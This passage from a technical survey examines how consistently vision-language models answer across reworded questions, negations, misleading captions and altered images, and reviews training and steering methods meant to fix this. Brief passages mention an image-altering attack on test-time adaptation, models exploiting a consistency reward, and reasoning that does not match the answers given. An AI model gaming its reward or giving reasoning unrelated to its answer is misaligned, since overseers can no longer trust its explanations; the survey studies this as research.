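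The method uses the image-first answer probabilities as the target. It calculates KL(p_image first ‖ p_question first) over the answer options and updates five layers of the language model to move the question-first probabilities towards the image-first ones. It then recalculates the target with the new weights. After three to five updates, depending on the model, it scores both orders and restores the original weights.

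They tested it on MMStar, whose questions require the image, RealWorldQA, which uses everyday scenes, and AI2D, which uses diagrams.

| Model and benchmark | Image first | Question first | Question first, adapted | Image first, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B, MMStar | 61.6% | 35.5% | 61.5% | 62.3% |
| InternVL2-8B, RealWorldQA | 61.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 62.1% |
| InternVL2-8B, AI2D | 83.6% | 64.5% | 83.0% | 83.6% |
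| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMStar | 62.1% | 45.3% | 58.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RealWorldQA | 67.8% | 60.0% | 64.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AI2D | 84.5% | 69.3% | 82.3% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMStar | 63.9% | 44.9% | 64.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, RealWorldQA | 71.6% | 65.5% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, AI2D | 88.0% | 78.5% | 87.0% | 88.5% |

Question-first accuracy rose in every case, by 4.1 to 26.1 points. The smallest gain is uncertain, because Gupta and Gandelsman elsewhere list 63.8% as Qwen2.5-VL's original question-first score on RealWorldQA, which would make the gain only 0.3 points.

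A user who controls the prompt can get nearly the same benefit without any training by putting the image first. In eight of the nine cases, the unadapted model with the image first was more accurate than the adapted model with the question first. Adapting the model as well raised image-first accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

On MMStar, InternVL2's question-first accuracy reached 61.5% with the one-way loss, but only 45.3% with a symmetric cross-entropy like the agreement loss in Test-Time Consistency, and 43.9% when the image-first target stayed fixed at its original value. Gupta and Gandelsman suggest that each update also sharpens the image-first answer, which then provides a stronger target. The same process could make the model more confident in a wrong image-first answer.

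The choice of layers to adapt made little difference on MMStar, where each of the six groups of layers Gupta and Gandelsman compared brought question-first accuracy to between 60.7% and 61.7%. They chose layers 18 to 22 because copying internal activity from the image-first run into the question-first run corrected many mistakes only from about layer 18 onwards.

Reasoning before answering also reduced the gap. On MMStar, the gap was 19.0 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B and 7.2 for the version that writes out its reasoning. On RealWorldQA, it fell only from 6.1 to 5.0 points.

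### Compared with training in advance

Chou and colleagues compared their adaptive method with a LLaVA-1.5 model they had fine-tuned on MM-R3's labelled training data. Each cell gives consistency, then accuracy.

| Task | Unchanged | Fine-tuned in advance | Adapted at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions | 48.6%, 36.2% | 63.8%, 42.6% | 79.1%, 39.6% |
| Restyled images | 19.0%, 9.6% | 50.9%, 25.5% | 33.9%, 17.9% |
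| Masked objects | 65.6%, 16.1% | 75.0%, 63.9% | 72.1%, 31.0% |

Fine-tuning gave higher accuracy than test-time adaptation on all three tasks, most clearly on masked objects. A model can learn something new from labels, whereas test-time adaptation can only change which of the model's existing answers is selected. Test-time adaptation was more consistent than fine-tuning only on reworded questions.

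Fine-tuning took 18 hours, after which each query took 9.2 seconds. Test-time adaptation needs no training in advance but takes 30.1 seconds per query. If both ran on the same hardware, the extra 20.9 seconds per query would add up to 18 hours after about 3,100 queries. During test-time adaptation, making the variants takes at most about half a second per query, and the gradient updates take most of the remaining time.

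Averaging the outputs uses fewer computing resources than adapting the weights. Kaya and colleagues found that averaging over 16 variants increased the time per query from 1.43 to 4.77 seconds and memory use from 4.60 to 8.75 gigabytes, though on a smaller model and a different processor.

Skipping unnecessary updates could also save time. *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied image classifiers based on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. On two datasets, fewer than 10% of adaptations corrected a wrong prediction. The rest either didn't change whether the prediction was correct or made a correct one wrong. Adapting only when altered views of an image led to different predictions made it possible to skip about 85% of adaptations with little or no loss of accuracy. The study did not test models that generate text, but the same check would suit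 Test-Time Consistency, which already compares the answers to every variant.

The methods also need different kinds of access:

| Method | Access needed | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on finished answers | Text output | None |
| Average the outputs | Probabilities for each next token | None |
| Adapt at test time | Weights and gradients | For one query, if reset |
| Fine-tune in advance | Weights, gradients and training data | Lasting |

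Users of a closed model can usually only take a vote among its answers or reword the prompt. With an open model, they can also handle altered images by steering its internal activity, without changing the weights.

Test-time adaptation is also harder to check before release. A developer can test a fine-tuned model once and give everyone the same weights, but adaptation produces different weights for each query. Two people who word the same question differently may still get different answers, because the model adapts to each query separately, using different variants. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that different inputs could lead to different solutions, and that adapting to one input may not correct a model's systematic biases. If most variants share a mistake, adaptation trains the model toward that mistake, as agreement rewards do.

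An attacker who alters an image could exploit this. If the system varies only the question, every variant contains the altered image, so the answers may agree on the attacker's chosen answer before adaptation begins. Neither Chou and colleagues nor Gupta and Gandelsman tested their methods against such attacks.

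## Testing with changed wording and misleading text

A model can learn to handle the rewordings it trained on without learning to handle others. Whitehead and colleagues' penalty, for example, helped far more on questions reworded by their own substitution rules than on questions reworded by people. Testing only with those rules would have made the method look far more useful than it was.

### A procedure for testing wording

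The following steps guard against this problem and several others:

1. Hold out some kinds of change as well as some questions and images. If a model trains on synonyms and back-translations, test it on human rewordings and negations.
2. Ask the original question several times at the temperature used in the test. This shows how often the model contradicts itself by chance when nothing has changed.
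3. Mix changes that should preserve the answer with changes that should alter it, such as a negation or a different colour.
4. Have people answer both versions of a sample of questions, to find out how many pairs are faulty.
5. Report all four outcomes for each kind of change. When a question has more than two possible answers, split the "both wrong" pairs into those that fit the answer map and those that don't.
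6. Add text that contradicts the image to some questions and true text to others, so that a model can't pass by always distrusting the text.

An average over all kinds of change can hide a complete failure on one of them. If 90% of the pairs are paraphrases and 10% are negations, a model that gets both answers right on 80% of the paraphrase pairs and none of the negation pairs still has a joint correctness of 72%.

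Chance can also shift the results of small tests considerably. With 100 independent pairs, a joint correctness of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points. The margin is wider when several pairs share an image, because a model that misreads the image is likely to fail on all of them.

### The Consensus Score

To test models on natural rewordings, Shah and colleagues built VQA-Rephrasings from 40,504 questions, each about a different image. Annotators saw each question with its answer and wrote three new wordings. Annotators then flagged 1,320 of the 121,512 rewordings (1.1%) for changed meaning or incorrect grammar, and these went back for rewriting.

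The Consensus Score, CS(k), looks at every possible set of k wordings from a group and gives the share of sets in which all k answers are correct. If a group has n wordings and the model answers m of them correctly, then

CS(k) = C(m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The table shows the score for four wordings of which the model answers three correctly.

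| k | Sets of k wordings | Sets with every answer correct | CS(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The score for a whole test is the average over its groups. CS(1) is the share of individual answers that are correct, and CS(2) is the share of pairs within each group in which both answers are correct.

A model that gives the same wrong answer to all four wordings has perfect agreement but a Consensus Score of zero for every k. Four different wrong answers also score zero, so the Consensus Score can't show how often a model repeats a mistake.

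Comparing scores for different values of k shows whether a model's correct answers are concentrated on the same questions. MUTAN, one of the models Shah and colleagues tested, scored 56.68% for k = 1 and 32.76% for k = 4. If its mistakes had been spread at random, the second score would have been about 10%.

However, the published scores for MUTAN cannot all be right. A group with exactly three correct answers adds 0.5 to CS(2), 0.25 to CS(3) and nothing to CS(4), so the gap between CS(2) and CS(4) must be at least twice the gap between CS(3) and CS(4). The published CS(3) of 38.94% is 6.18 points above CS(4), so CS(2) should be at least 12.36 points above CS(4), but the published CS(2) of 43.63% is only 10.87 points above it.

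The Consensus Score is also lenient because it counts any answer with credit above zero as correct, including answers that the standard VQA accuracy measure gives only partial credit. MUTAN's CS(1) was 56.68%, while its ordinary accuracy averaged 49.9% over all four wordings, with 59.08% on the original questions and 46.87% on the rewordings.

### MM-R3

The MM-R3 benchmark from Chou and colleagues has three tasks:

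- For reworded questions, GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of each question, 3,516 in all. The questions came from OK-VQA and from a dataset about infographics.
- For restyled images, an image network redrew 1,332 photographs of landmarks and rooms in four styles, one of them greyscale. The model describes each place in two sentences.
- For masked objects, lines, shapes or blocks of colour cover an object in each of 1,500 photographs. The model says what kind of object lies behind the mask.

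GPT-3.5 was given each question with its correct answer and told to rephrase the question so that the answer stayed the same. This doesn't guarantee a paraphrase, because questions with different meanings can have the same answer. People judged that 93% of 300 sampled rewordings and 86% of 300 restyled images had the same meaning as the originals. Another VLM, InternVL, checked every reworded question and accepted 88%.

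#### How MM-R3 scores answers

Accuracy is the share of responses that contain the reference answer word for word. A second measure uses a language model to score how similar each response is to the reference. To measure consistency, the same language model compares the responses with one another. MM-R3 reports their average similarity and the share of pairs with similarity above 0.7.

The threshold can treat compatible answers as contradictory. "Person" and "baseball player" have a similarity of only 0.544, so a model that answered "person" under one mask and "baseball player" under another would count as inconsistent, even if the hidden object was a baseball player.

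MM-R3 also combines correctness and consistency into one score, their harmonic mean. On masked objects, BLIP-2 and GPT-4o have nearly the same score (48.1 and 48.6), although BLIP-2 is much more consistent (82.4% versus 49.5%) and much less accurate (27.9% versus 51.7%).

#### What nine models did

The table shows seven of the nine models. The second column gives consistency when the model received the same question four times.

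| Model | Consistency, same question repeated | Consistency, reworded | Accuracy, reworded | Consistency, masked | Accuracy, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 60.9% | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4V | 76.1% | 55.3% | 50.2% | 34.4% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.8% | 58.3% | 39.4% | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 93.3% | 55.3% | 36.3% | 30.7% | 20.1% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 58.6% | 36.7% | 30.4% | 27.6% | 24.5% |
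| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 48.5% | 31.0% | 68.0% | 28.7% |
| BLIP-2 | 100% | 48.2% | 25.1% | 82.4% | 27.9% |

No model gave consistent answers to more than 61% of reworded pairs. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but it is still useful to know that the most accurate model was not the most consistent on either task. In a study of 100 examples, people were 66% accurate and 95% consistent on masked objects, so people can find a task difficult and still answer it consistently.

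BLIP-2's high consistency on masked objects came largely from repeated mistakes. Chou and colleagues found that 77.8% of BLIP-2's incorrect answers were consistent, compared with 28.6% of Gemini's.

A test needs this baseline because a model can contradict itself even on identical input. In the column for repeated questions, mPLUG-Owl2 often did so, whereas BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer every time because they ran at a temperature of zero. mPLUG-Owl2's 36.7% on reworded questions matches the result Chou and colleagues list for a temperature of 0.7. At 0.2 it reached 48.6%, level with LLaVA-1.5, so the 12-point gap between the two models in the table may be due to their temperature settings.

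Larger models were not always more consistent. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 was more accurate on masked objects than the 7-billion-parameter version (34.9% versus 28.7%) but less consistent (64.6% versus 68.0%).

#### The adapter

Chou and colleagues also trained a small adapter for BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5. The adapter compresses the image and question embeddings into a single vector, then turns that vector into a prefix of three embeddings. The language model receives this prefix followed by the original embeddings. Only the adapter's weights change during training.

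The adapter made both models about 10 points more consistent on reworded questions, while LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose by only 1.8 points. Averaged over all three tasks, consistency improved by 5.7 points for BLIP-2 and 12.5 for LLaVA-1.5. On the ordinary OK-VQA test, LLaVA-1.5's score fell slightly, from 58.04% to 57.12%.

The abstract describes the adapter as "trained to minimize inconsistency across prompts", but the only loss in the implementation details is cross-entropy, which does not compare answers with one another. The training and test examples also came from the same process, with different questions and images but the same kinds of change. The gains therefore show that supervised training on these changes helps with new examples of them, but not how the adapter would perform on a new style of image or on questions reworded by people.

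### Negated questions

NegVQA uses two-option questions that GPT-4o negated, which should change the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 VLMs from seven families on the original and negated questions. Accuracy was an average of 29.7 points lower on the negated ones.

| Model | Original questions | Negated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2% | 72.7% |
| Molmo-72B | 87.5% | 74.5% |
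| Cambrian-34B | 87.4% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.8% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3% | 40.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 55.3% | 28.9% |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, Qwen2-VL-72B did best on the original questions, but Molmo-72B did better than it on the negated ones. They still call Qwen2-VL-72B the best model. The researchers also answered 100 negated questions themselves and got 89% right. Most of their errors were on questions that needed specialist knowledge, so faulty negations alone can't explain the models' larger drops in accuracy.

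These accuracies only set limits on joint correctness, which for Qwen2-VL-72B must lie between 64.9% and 72.7%.

#### Why a better model can do worse

Zhang and colleagues found hints of a U-shaped trend, in which accuracy on negated questions first falls as models get larger and then recovers. They explain it as the combined effect of two abilities, answering the original questions and understanding negation. Suppose a model takes account of the word "not" on 20% of questions and otherwise answers as if it weren't there. If it gets 70% of the original questions right, it should get 38% of the negated ones right (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3). If its accuracy on the originals rises to 90% but it overlooks "not" just as often, its accuracy on the negated questions drops to 26%.

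Reversing the same calculation suggests that Qwen2-VL-72B takes account of the negation in roughly 77% of questions and Molmo-1B in roughly 21%.

The trend with model size is less certain. Cambrian's accuracy fell from 55.7% at 8 billion parameters to 50.3% at 13 billion, then rose to 59.9% at 34 billion. Its accuracy on the original questions was nearly the same at the first two sizes (83.8% and 83.6%), so a change in its ability to answer them can't explain the drop. In the Qwen2-VL and Molmo families, the larger models did better than the smaller ones throughout.

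Models may struggle with negation partly because they see few examples of it in training. Only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA contain the word "not". Zhang and colleagues suggest adding negated questions to the training data but did not test this.

### Stability and sensitivity in one test

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* measures stability under paraphrase and sensitivity to changed meaning on the same captions. It tests image-text encoders, which turn an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and score the match by their cosine similarity. Let s(I, c) be the score for image I and its original caption c. The method, LGIP, calculates three quantities:

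- Invariance error is the average absolute difference between s(I, c) and the score of a paraphrase. Lower is better.
- The sensitivity gap is the average of s(I, c) minus the score of a caption with a wrong object, colour or number. Higher is better.
- The positive rate is the share of these wrong captions that score below the original. Chance is 0.5.

The captions come from 40,000 COCO images with five captions each. Simple paraphrases add phrases such as "a photo of", and more advanced ones change the grammar or substitute synonyms. A rule creates wrong captions by swapping one word for another from a short list, so "cat" might become "person".

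| Encoder | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.896 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.866 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| SigLIP large | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.538 |
| SigLIP2 base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.649 |
| SigLIP base | 0.055 | −0.017 | 0.474 |

Measuring only stability under paraphrase misses a large difference between OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 and SigLIP large. The two are almost equally stable, but OpenCLIP scores the original caption higher than the wrong one about nine times in ten, while SigLIP large does so only slightly more than half the time.

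Sensitivity alone would be misleading too, because an encoder could react to any change of wording, even one that didn't matter. When LGIP also paraphrased captions before making them wrong, CLIP ViT-B/16's positive rate fell from 0.866 to 0.747, so changes of style sometimes had more effect than an error in the content.

The invariance error and the gap both depend on the scale of an encoder's scores. Halving every score would halve both without changing how the captions rank. Dividing the gap by the invariance error cancels the scale. This ratio is 5 for OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 and about 0.2 for both SigLIP large and SigLIP2.

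Results also depend on the choice of paraphrases. EVA02-CLIP's error rose from 0.004 on simple paraphrases to 0.009 on advanced ones. The study's figures show slightly lower errors on advanced paraphrases for the four SigLIP encoders, although the study describes an increase across all models.

The automatic edits can also produce captions that are still true. A picture of three dogs also contains two dogs, and "orange" may be a fruit instead of a colour. OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 did worst on wrong numbers, with a positive rate of 0.76 compared with 0.96 for objects, but such captions may explain some of that difference.

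These results don't carry over directly to VLMs that answer questions. Many of these VLMs take their image encoder from a model like CLIP, but a language model processes the question, so both properties need to be tested in these VLMs too.

### Misleading captions and false reasoning

Adding a false statement about the image is a harder test than paraphrasing or negating the question, and the model should notice the statement and ignore it. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, using questions about counting and spatial relations from five test sets.

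Each misleading text states a wrong answer to the question. In one condition, the text is a caption. If the question asks how many chairs are in the image and "five" is wrong, the caption reads "This is an image with five chairs." In another condition, the false statement opens the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and the model continues from there. A person looking at the picture would have little trouble answering correctly in either condition.

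The five open models, SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial, all started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B and went through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. The closed models were o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

#### How far accuracy fell

Zhao and colleagues report that false captions and false reasoning both substantially reduced the open models' accuracy. For VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, false reasoning pushed the average probability of the correct option close to zero. The two models' uncertainty over the options changed only moderately, so they were confident in their wrong answers.

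Ending the false caption with a warning that it might be wrong, or continuing the false reasoning with "But I think", could restore much of the lost accuracy. When the added text was true, it raised accuracy, and the warning lowered it. The models relied on the text and its stated confidence more than they checked either against the image.

Giving the models the option to answer "I'm not sure" did not help. Vision-R1 chose it on 0.3% of questions with a false caption and ViGoRL-Spatial on 9.9%, and accuracy tended to fall.

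A model's confidence on the unaltered question also only weakly predicted whether its answer would stay correct after the false caption. Zhao and colleagues paired each question that a model still answered correctly after the caption with one that it no longer did. In 64% to 73% of these pairs, the model had originally given the correct answer a higher probability on the question it still got right, compared with 50% expected by chance. Testing with unaltered questions therefore can't replace testing with misleading ones.

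The closed models lost less accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least. They often detected that the caption and image disagreed, but sometimes tried to reconcile them. For example, one model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit the caption.

The comparison between open and closed models on false reasoning is not quite fair. The researchers could write the false statement directly into the start of an open model's reasoning, but could only instruct the closed models to begin with it. They also excluded refusals and empty responses when calculating the closed models' accuracy.

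#### Whether the reasoning matched the answer

Zhao and colleagues then asked a language model, Qwen3-32B, whether the conclusion of each chain of thought matched the final answer. They call this measure "faithfulness", but it compares only the written text, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning caused the answer. Two other language models repeated the check, and all three agreed on 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the test set.

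Many correct answers that followed false reasoning failed this check. A model might write that the cat is to the right of the sofa and then choose "left", which is correct. The open models that best withstood the false text also had the most mismatches, even on unaltered questions. They stayed accurate because their answers didn't depend on their reasoning, so a user who read the reasoning would often reach the wrong conclusion. The closed models' reasoning matched their answers much more often. The open models' reasoning matched their answers more often with false captions, which they often ignored entirely when they answered correctly.

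A separate experiment supports the idea that the reasoning contributed little to the answers. Zhao and colleagues inserted a short, empty chain of thought so that the models answered at once. In 23 of 25 comparisons, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points. In the other two, on a small set of multi-step questions, accuracy rose by 5 to 6 points.

### Training on misleading text

To see how these weaknesses arise, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions, adding 2,100 geometry problems in some runs. The model received the full reward only for a correct answer in the right format. Benchmark accuracy rose during training, but the model's reasoning matched its answers less and less often.

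They then added both true and misleading text to the training data. Each spatial or counting question had a 10% chance of appearing with each of four additions: a false caption, a true caption, false opening reasoning or true opening reasoning. It had a 60% chance of staying unchanged.

Using only false captions would teach a shortcut. On a question with two options, the model could pick the one the caption didn't support without using the image. Using equal numbers of true and false captions removes this shortcut, because the caption then gives no information about which of the two options is correct. With four options, the one the caption supports is correct half the time, while each of the others is correct only a sixth of the time. A model that can't interpret the image would therefore still do best by choosing the option the caption supports.

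The augmented model came close to its normal accuracy when it saw false captions, and it did about as well as before on unaltered questions. It improved less on false reasoning, even though it had trained on both. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models treat a caption as extra information but tend to continue a chain of thought once it has begun. The test used only these two kinds of misleading text, so it doesn't show whether the model would resist a different kind, such as a false claim in the question itself.

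Augmentation did not stop the reasoning from becoming less consistent with the answers. Rewarding a match between the two did stop this, but combining the reward with augmentation made training unstable and added little robustness. According to the plain-language summary of *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, models may learn to exploit the reward instead of improving their visual reasoning.

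#### ACRE and CORA

Two other methods also reward a match between reasoning and answer. ACRE shuffles the answer options and rewards reasoning that still leads to the same answer. Suppose the reasoning concludes that the cat is to the left of the sofa. If the options are "A. right, B. left", the model should choose B. If they are reordered to "A. left, B. right", it should choose A. A model that chooses B both times is relying on the option's letter instead of its own reasoning.

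Passing this check shows that the written reasoning is enough to pick out an answer whatever the order of the options. The reasoning can still be false, so this reward has to be combined with one for correctness. The check also works only on questions that have a list of options to shuffle.

CORA trains a separate scorer to judge whether the reasoning matches the answer. In principle, such a scorer can also handle answers in the model's own words. But a high score is only as reliable as the scorer, and reinforcement learning also rewards the model when the scorer wrongly accepts a match. Even the three large language models that Zhao and colleagues used as judges disagreed on 6% to 11% of cases. A fair test of such a method would therefore use a different judge from the one that supplied the reward, and would measure how often the answer was correct as well as how often it matched the reasoning.

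## Testing with changed and attacked images

A photograph can be tilted, underexposed or recompressed before it reaches a model, even when nobody intends to cause a mistake. Researchers have tried to keep answers consistent under such changes by training models on images with these changes and by steering models as they answer.

### Training on rotated images

Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency as Inductive Bias*, train VLMs to answer correctly on both an image and a rotated copy of it. Their method, ConsistRoll, uses 8,082 maths and logic questions. It rotates an image only if the question contains no words for position or direction, such as "left", "top" or "clockwise". About 7,000 questions pass this filter, and the method uses ordinary GRPO for the rest.

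The filter uses only the text of the question, not the image. "What number is on the card?" contains no direction word, but turning the card upside down changes a 6 into a 9. Zou and colleagues warn that their reward can be wrong for text-heavy images and other tasks that depend on orientation.

Ordinary GRPO would sample four rollouts for one image. ConsistRoll instead samples two for the original image and two for a rotated copy, and compares all four in a single group. Each correct rollout earns a reward of 1. The method also pairs the first rollout for the original with the first for the rotated copy, and the second with the second. If both rollouts in a pair are correct, each earns a bonus λ of 0.5. The published formula also requires their answers to agree, which is redundant when a question has only one correct answer.

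The next table shows the advantages for four rollouts, of which only the last is wrong.

| Rollout | Separate groups | One group, no bonus | One group, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1, correct | 0 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| Original 2, correct | 0 | +0.58 | 0 |
| Rotated 1, correct | +1 | +0.58 | +0.82 |
| Rotated 2, wrong | −1 | −1.73 | −1.63 |

The second original rollout is as correct as the first, but it gets an advantage of zero because the rollout paired with it was wrong. ConVLM's sample-wise reward adds the same kind of noise.

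Putting both views in one group helps most when the model always succeeds on the original image and always fails on the rotated copy. The correct rollouts then get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, whereas every advantage would be zero if the views were in separate groups. The bonus doesn't affect these values, because no pair has two correct answers.

The bonus has a separate effect. If the model is correct with probability p₀ on the original and p₁ on the rotated copy, the average reward is

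(p₀ + p₁)/2 + λp₀p₁

When p₀ is 0.9 and p₁ is 0.3, the slope of this reward is 0.95 for the rotated copy and 0.65 for the original, so the same improvement raises the reward more when it is made on the weaker view. Without the bonus, both slopes would be 0.5. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that GRPO's normalisation changes these weights in practice.

#### Results on ordinary benchmarks

| Model and type of test | Untrained | GRPO | ConsistRoll |
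|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, maths and logic | 42.1 | 43.1 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, general | 64.9 | 63.4 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, hallucination | 40.3 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, maths and logic | 50.3 | 50.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general | 71.8 | 67.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hallucination | 45.0 | 46.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, maths and logic | 56.1 | 57.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, general | 75.8 | 72.3 | 76.6 |
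| Qwen3-VL-4B, hallucination | 49.7 | 50.7 | 51.8 |

ConsistRoll beat GRPO in every row. Its largest gain over GRPO, 4.5 points for the 7B model on general tests, is less impressive than it looks, partly because that model finished only 0.5 points above the untrained one. The average also counts one open-ended test, LLaVA-in-the-Wild, four times, once for its overall score and once for each of its three parts. On the other three general tests, ConsistRoll's lead over GRPO averages 0.5 points.

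A small test also inflates the 7B model's average gain of 2.2 points in maths and logic. The model scored 33.3% on JMMMU-Math with GRPO and 40.0% with ConsistRoll. These scores fit a test of 30 questions, so the difference is two correct answers. Without that test, the average gain is about 1.7 points.

#### Whether answers survive rotation

Zou and colleagues tested stability directly on 754 geometry questions from the GeoQA dataset, each with an original and a rotated diagram.

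| Model | Correct only on the original | Correct only on the rotated copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 78 | 57 | 135 |
| With GRPO | 65 | 55 | 120 |
| With ConsistRoll | 43 | 51 | 94 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 58 | 46 | 104 |
| With GRPO | 48 | 43 | 91 |
| With ConsistRoll | 22 | 35 | 57 |

For the 3B model, the share of pairs with both answers correct or both wrong rose from 84.1% with GRPO to 87.5% with ConsistRoll. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the published percentages are 88.15% and 91.85%, but the counts give 87.9% and 92.4%.

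These figures don't show how often the model answers both the original and the rotated copy correctly. A question can leave the first column because the model now gets the rotated copy right, or because it now gets the original wrong too. The reward favours the first outcome, and the benchmark gains suggest that it was more common, but confirming this would require counts of the pairs with both answers right and the pairs with both wrong.

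#### What the ablations separate

The ablations on Qwen2.5-VL-7B use the mean of the maths, general and hallucination averages.

| Training | Overall average |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.91 |
| Both views, no bonus | 55.35 |
| Bonus for agreement, right or wrong | 55.22 |
| Full method, λ = 0.1 | 56.34 |
| Full method, λ = 0.5 | 57.45 |
| Full method, λ = 1.0 | 55.98 |

The bonus added 2.1 points to the run that already used rotated images, which is a fairer measure of its value than the 2.5-point lead over GRPO. Zou and colleagues describe the second row as ordinary data augmentation. But if that run followed their published algorithm with λ set to zero, it still compared both views in one group, which ordinary augmentation would not do.

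The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. The table's results use the default λ, which scored best on the same benchmarks, and this favours the full method. The run that rewarded any agreement also has the same three hallucination scores as the full method, to two decimal places. This looks like a copying error, so the third row may be wrong.

Zou and colleagues also tried random noise in place of rotation. The noise version scored higher than GRPO on the maths average (52.0 against 50.6) and the general average (70.4 against 67.8), but lower on the hallucination average (45.2 against 46.3). Rotation scored higher than noise on all three. Neither version trains the model on noise chosen to mislead it.

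### VISFLIP and the answers that change

A fixed set of altered images may hardly affect one model and badly affect another. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* therefore introduces VISFLIP, a benchmark that builds a separate test for each model. It first records the model's answer to the original image, then draws random variants until it has one that changes the answer and one that doesn't. Otherwise, it stops after 15 variants without a change, or after 50 in total.

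The variants are mild. They include exposure shifts of about half a stop, rotations of 1.5 to 4 degrees for medical images, smudged lenses, motion blur and repeated JPEG compression. Each of the three datasets, which cover science questions, robot scenes and medical images, has three kinds of change. With two models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, there are 18 settings.

Even strong models changed some answers on the science questions when the exposure shifted:

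| Model | Accuracy on original images | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

These rates probably overstate the effect of any one exposure shift, because the flip rate seems to count an image if any of several variants changes the answer. The rates are close to how often VISFLIP's search found a suitable pair of variants across all three kinds of change on the same dataset, which was 49% of attempts for Qwen and 63% for Gemma.

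#### How FLIPDIR steers the model

FLIPDIR tries to restore the original answer without retraining the model:

1. For images whose answers flipped, it records the model's internal activity at one layer for both the original and the variant, and subtracts one from the other.
2. It finds the eight directions that account for most of these differences.
3. While the model answers a new question, it checks the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely next tokens. Steering starts when the gap falls below 0.3 and stops when it rises above 0.7.
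4. While steering is on, it shrinks the part of the activity that lies along the eight directions.

The new activity is h − αUUᵀh, where h is the current activity, U holds the eight directions, and α sets the strength. In a simplified case with two numbers and the single direction (1, 0), an α of 0.5 changes activity of (3, 4) to (1.5, 4).

The gap in the third step helps identify where the original and flipped answers diverge. Among tokens where they diverged, 93.0% had a gap below 0.3, compared with 11.7% of other tokens. But other tokens are far more common, so judging from the published counts, about four in five low-gap tokens were not where the answers diverged. Steering only at low-gap tokens still worked better than steering at every token in all six comparisons.

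FLIPDIR needs separate calibration for each model, dataset and kind of change, so someone has to know in advance whether to expect smudges or blur.

#### Recovery and preservation

VISFLIP compares the model's answers with its own original answer and reports three scores. C is the share of original images on which the answer stays the same, N is the same share for harmless variants, and F is the share of flipped variants on which the original answer returns. On the science questions, Gemma's original answer was wrong more than half the time, so a recovery can count as successful even when the model returns to a wrong answer.

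The benchmark scores each method by the harmonic mean of C, N and F. FLIPDIR scored highest in all 18 settings, beating the best alternative by an average of 2.8 points. The score is useful for comparing steering methods, but it can't show whether steering is worthwhile. The unmodified model has a C and N of 100% and an F of 0% by construction, so it scores zero, while guessing at random among four options would score 25%.

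A better guide is how often answers must flip before steering does more good than harm. On altered images, FLIPDIR keeps more original answers than the unmodified model only if the share of variants that flip is above

(1 − N) / (1 − N + F)

The last column of this table applies the formula to the published results.

| Setting | C | N | F | Break-even flip share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, robot scenes, smudged lens | 94.1% | 94.0% | 66.3% | 8% |
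| Qwen3-VL-8B, science, exposure | 87.4% | 87.9% | 64.5% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, medical, out-of-focus blur | 80.2% | 81.5% | 44.7% | 29% |
| Gemma-3-12B, robot scenes, smudged lens | 87.8% | 86.4% | 56.2% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-12B, science, exposure | 70.2% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 38% |

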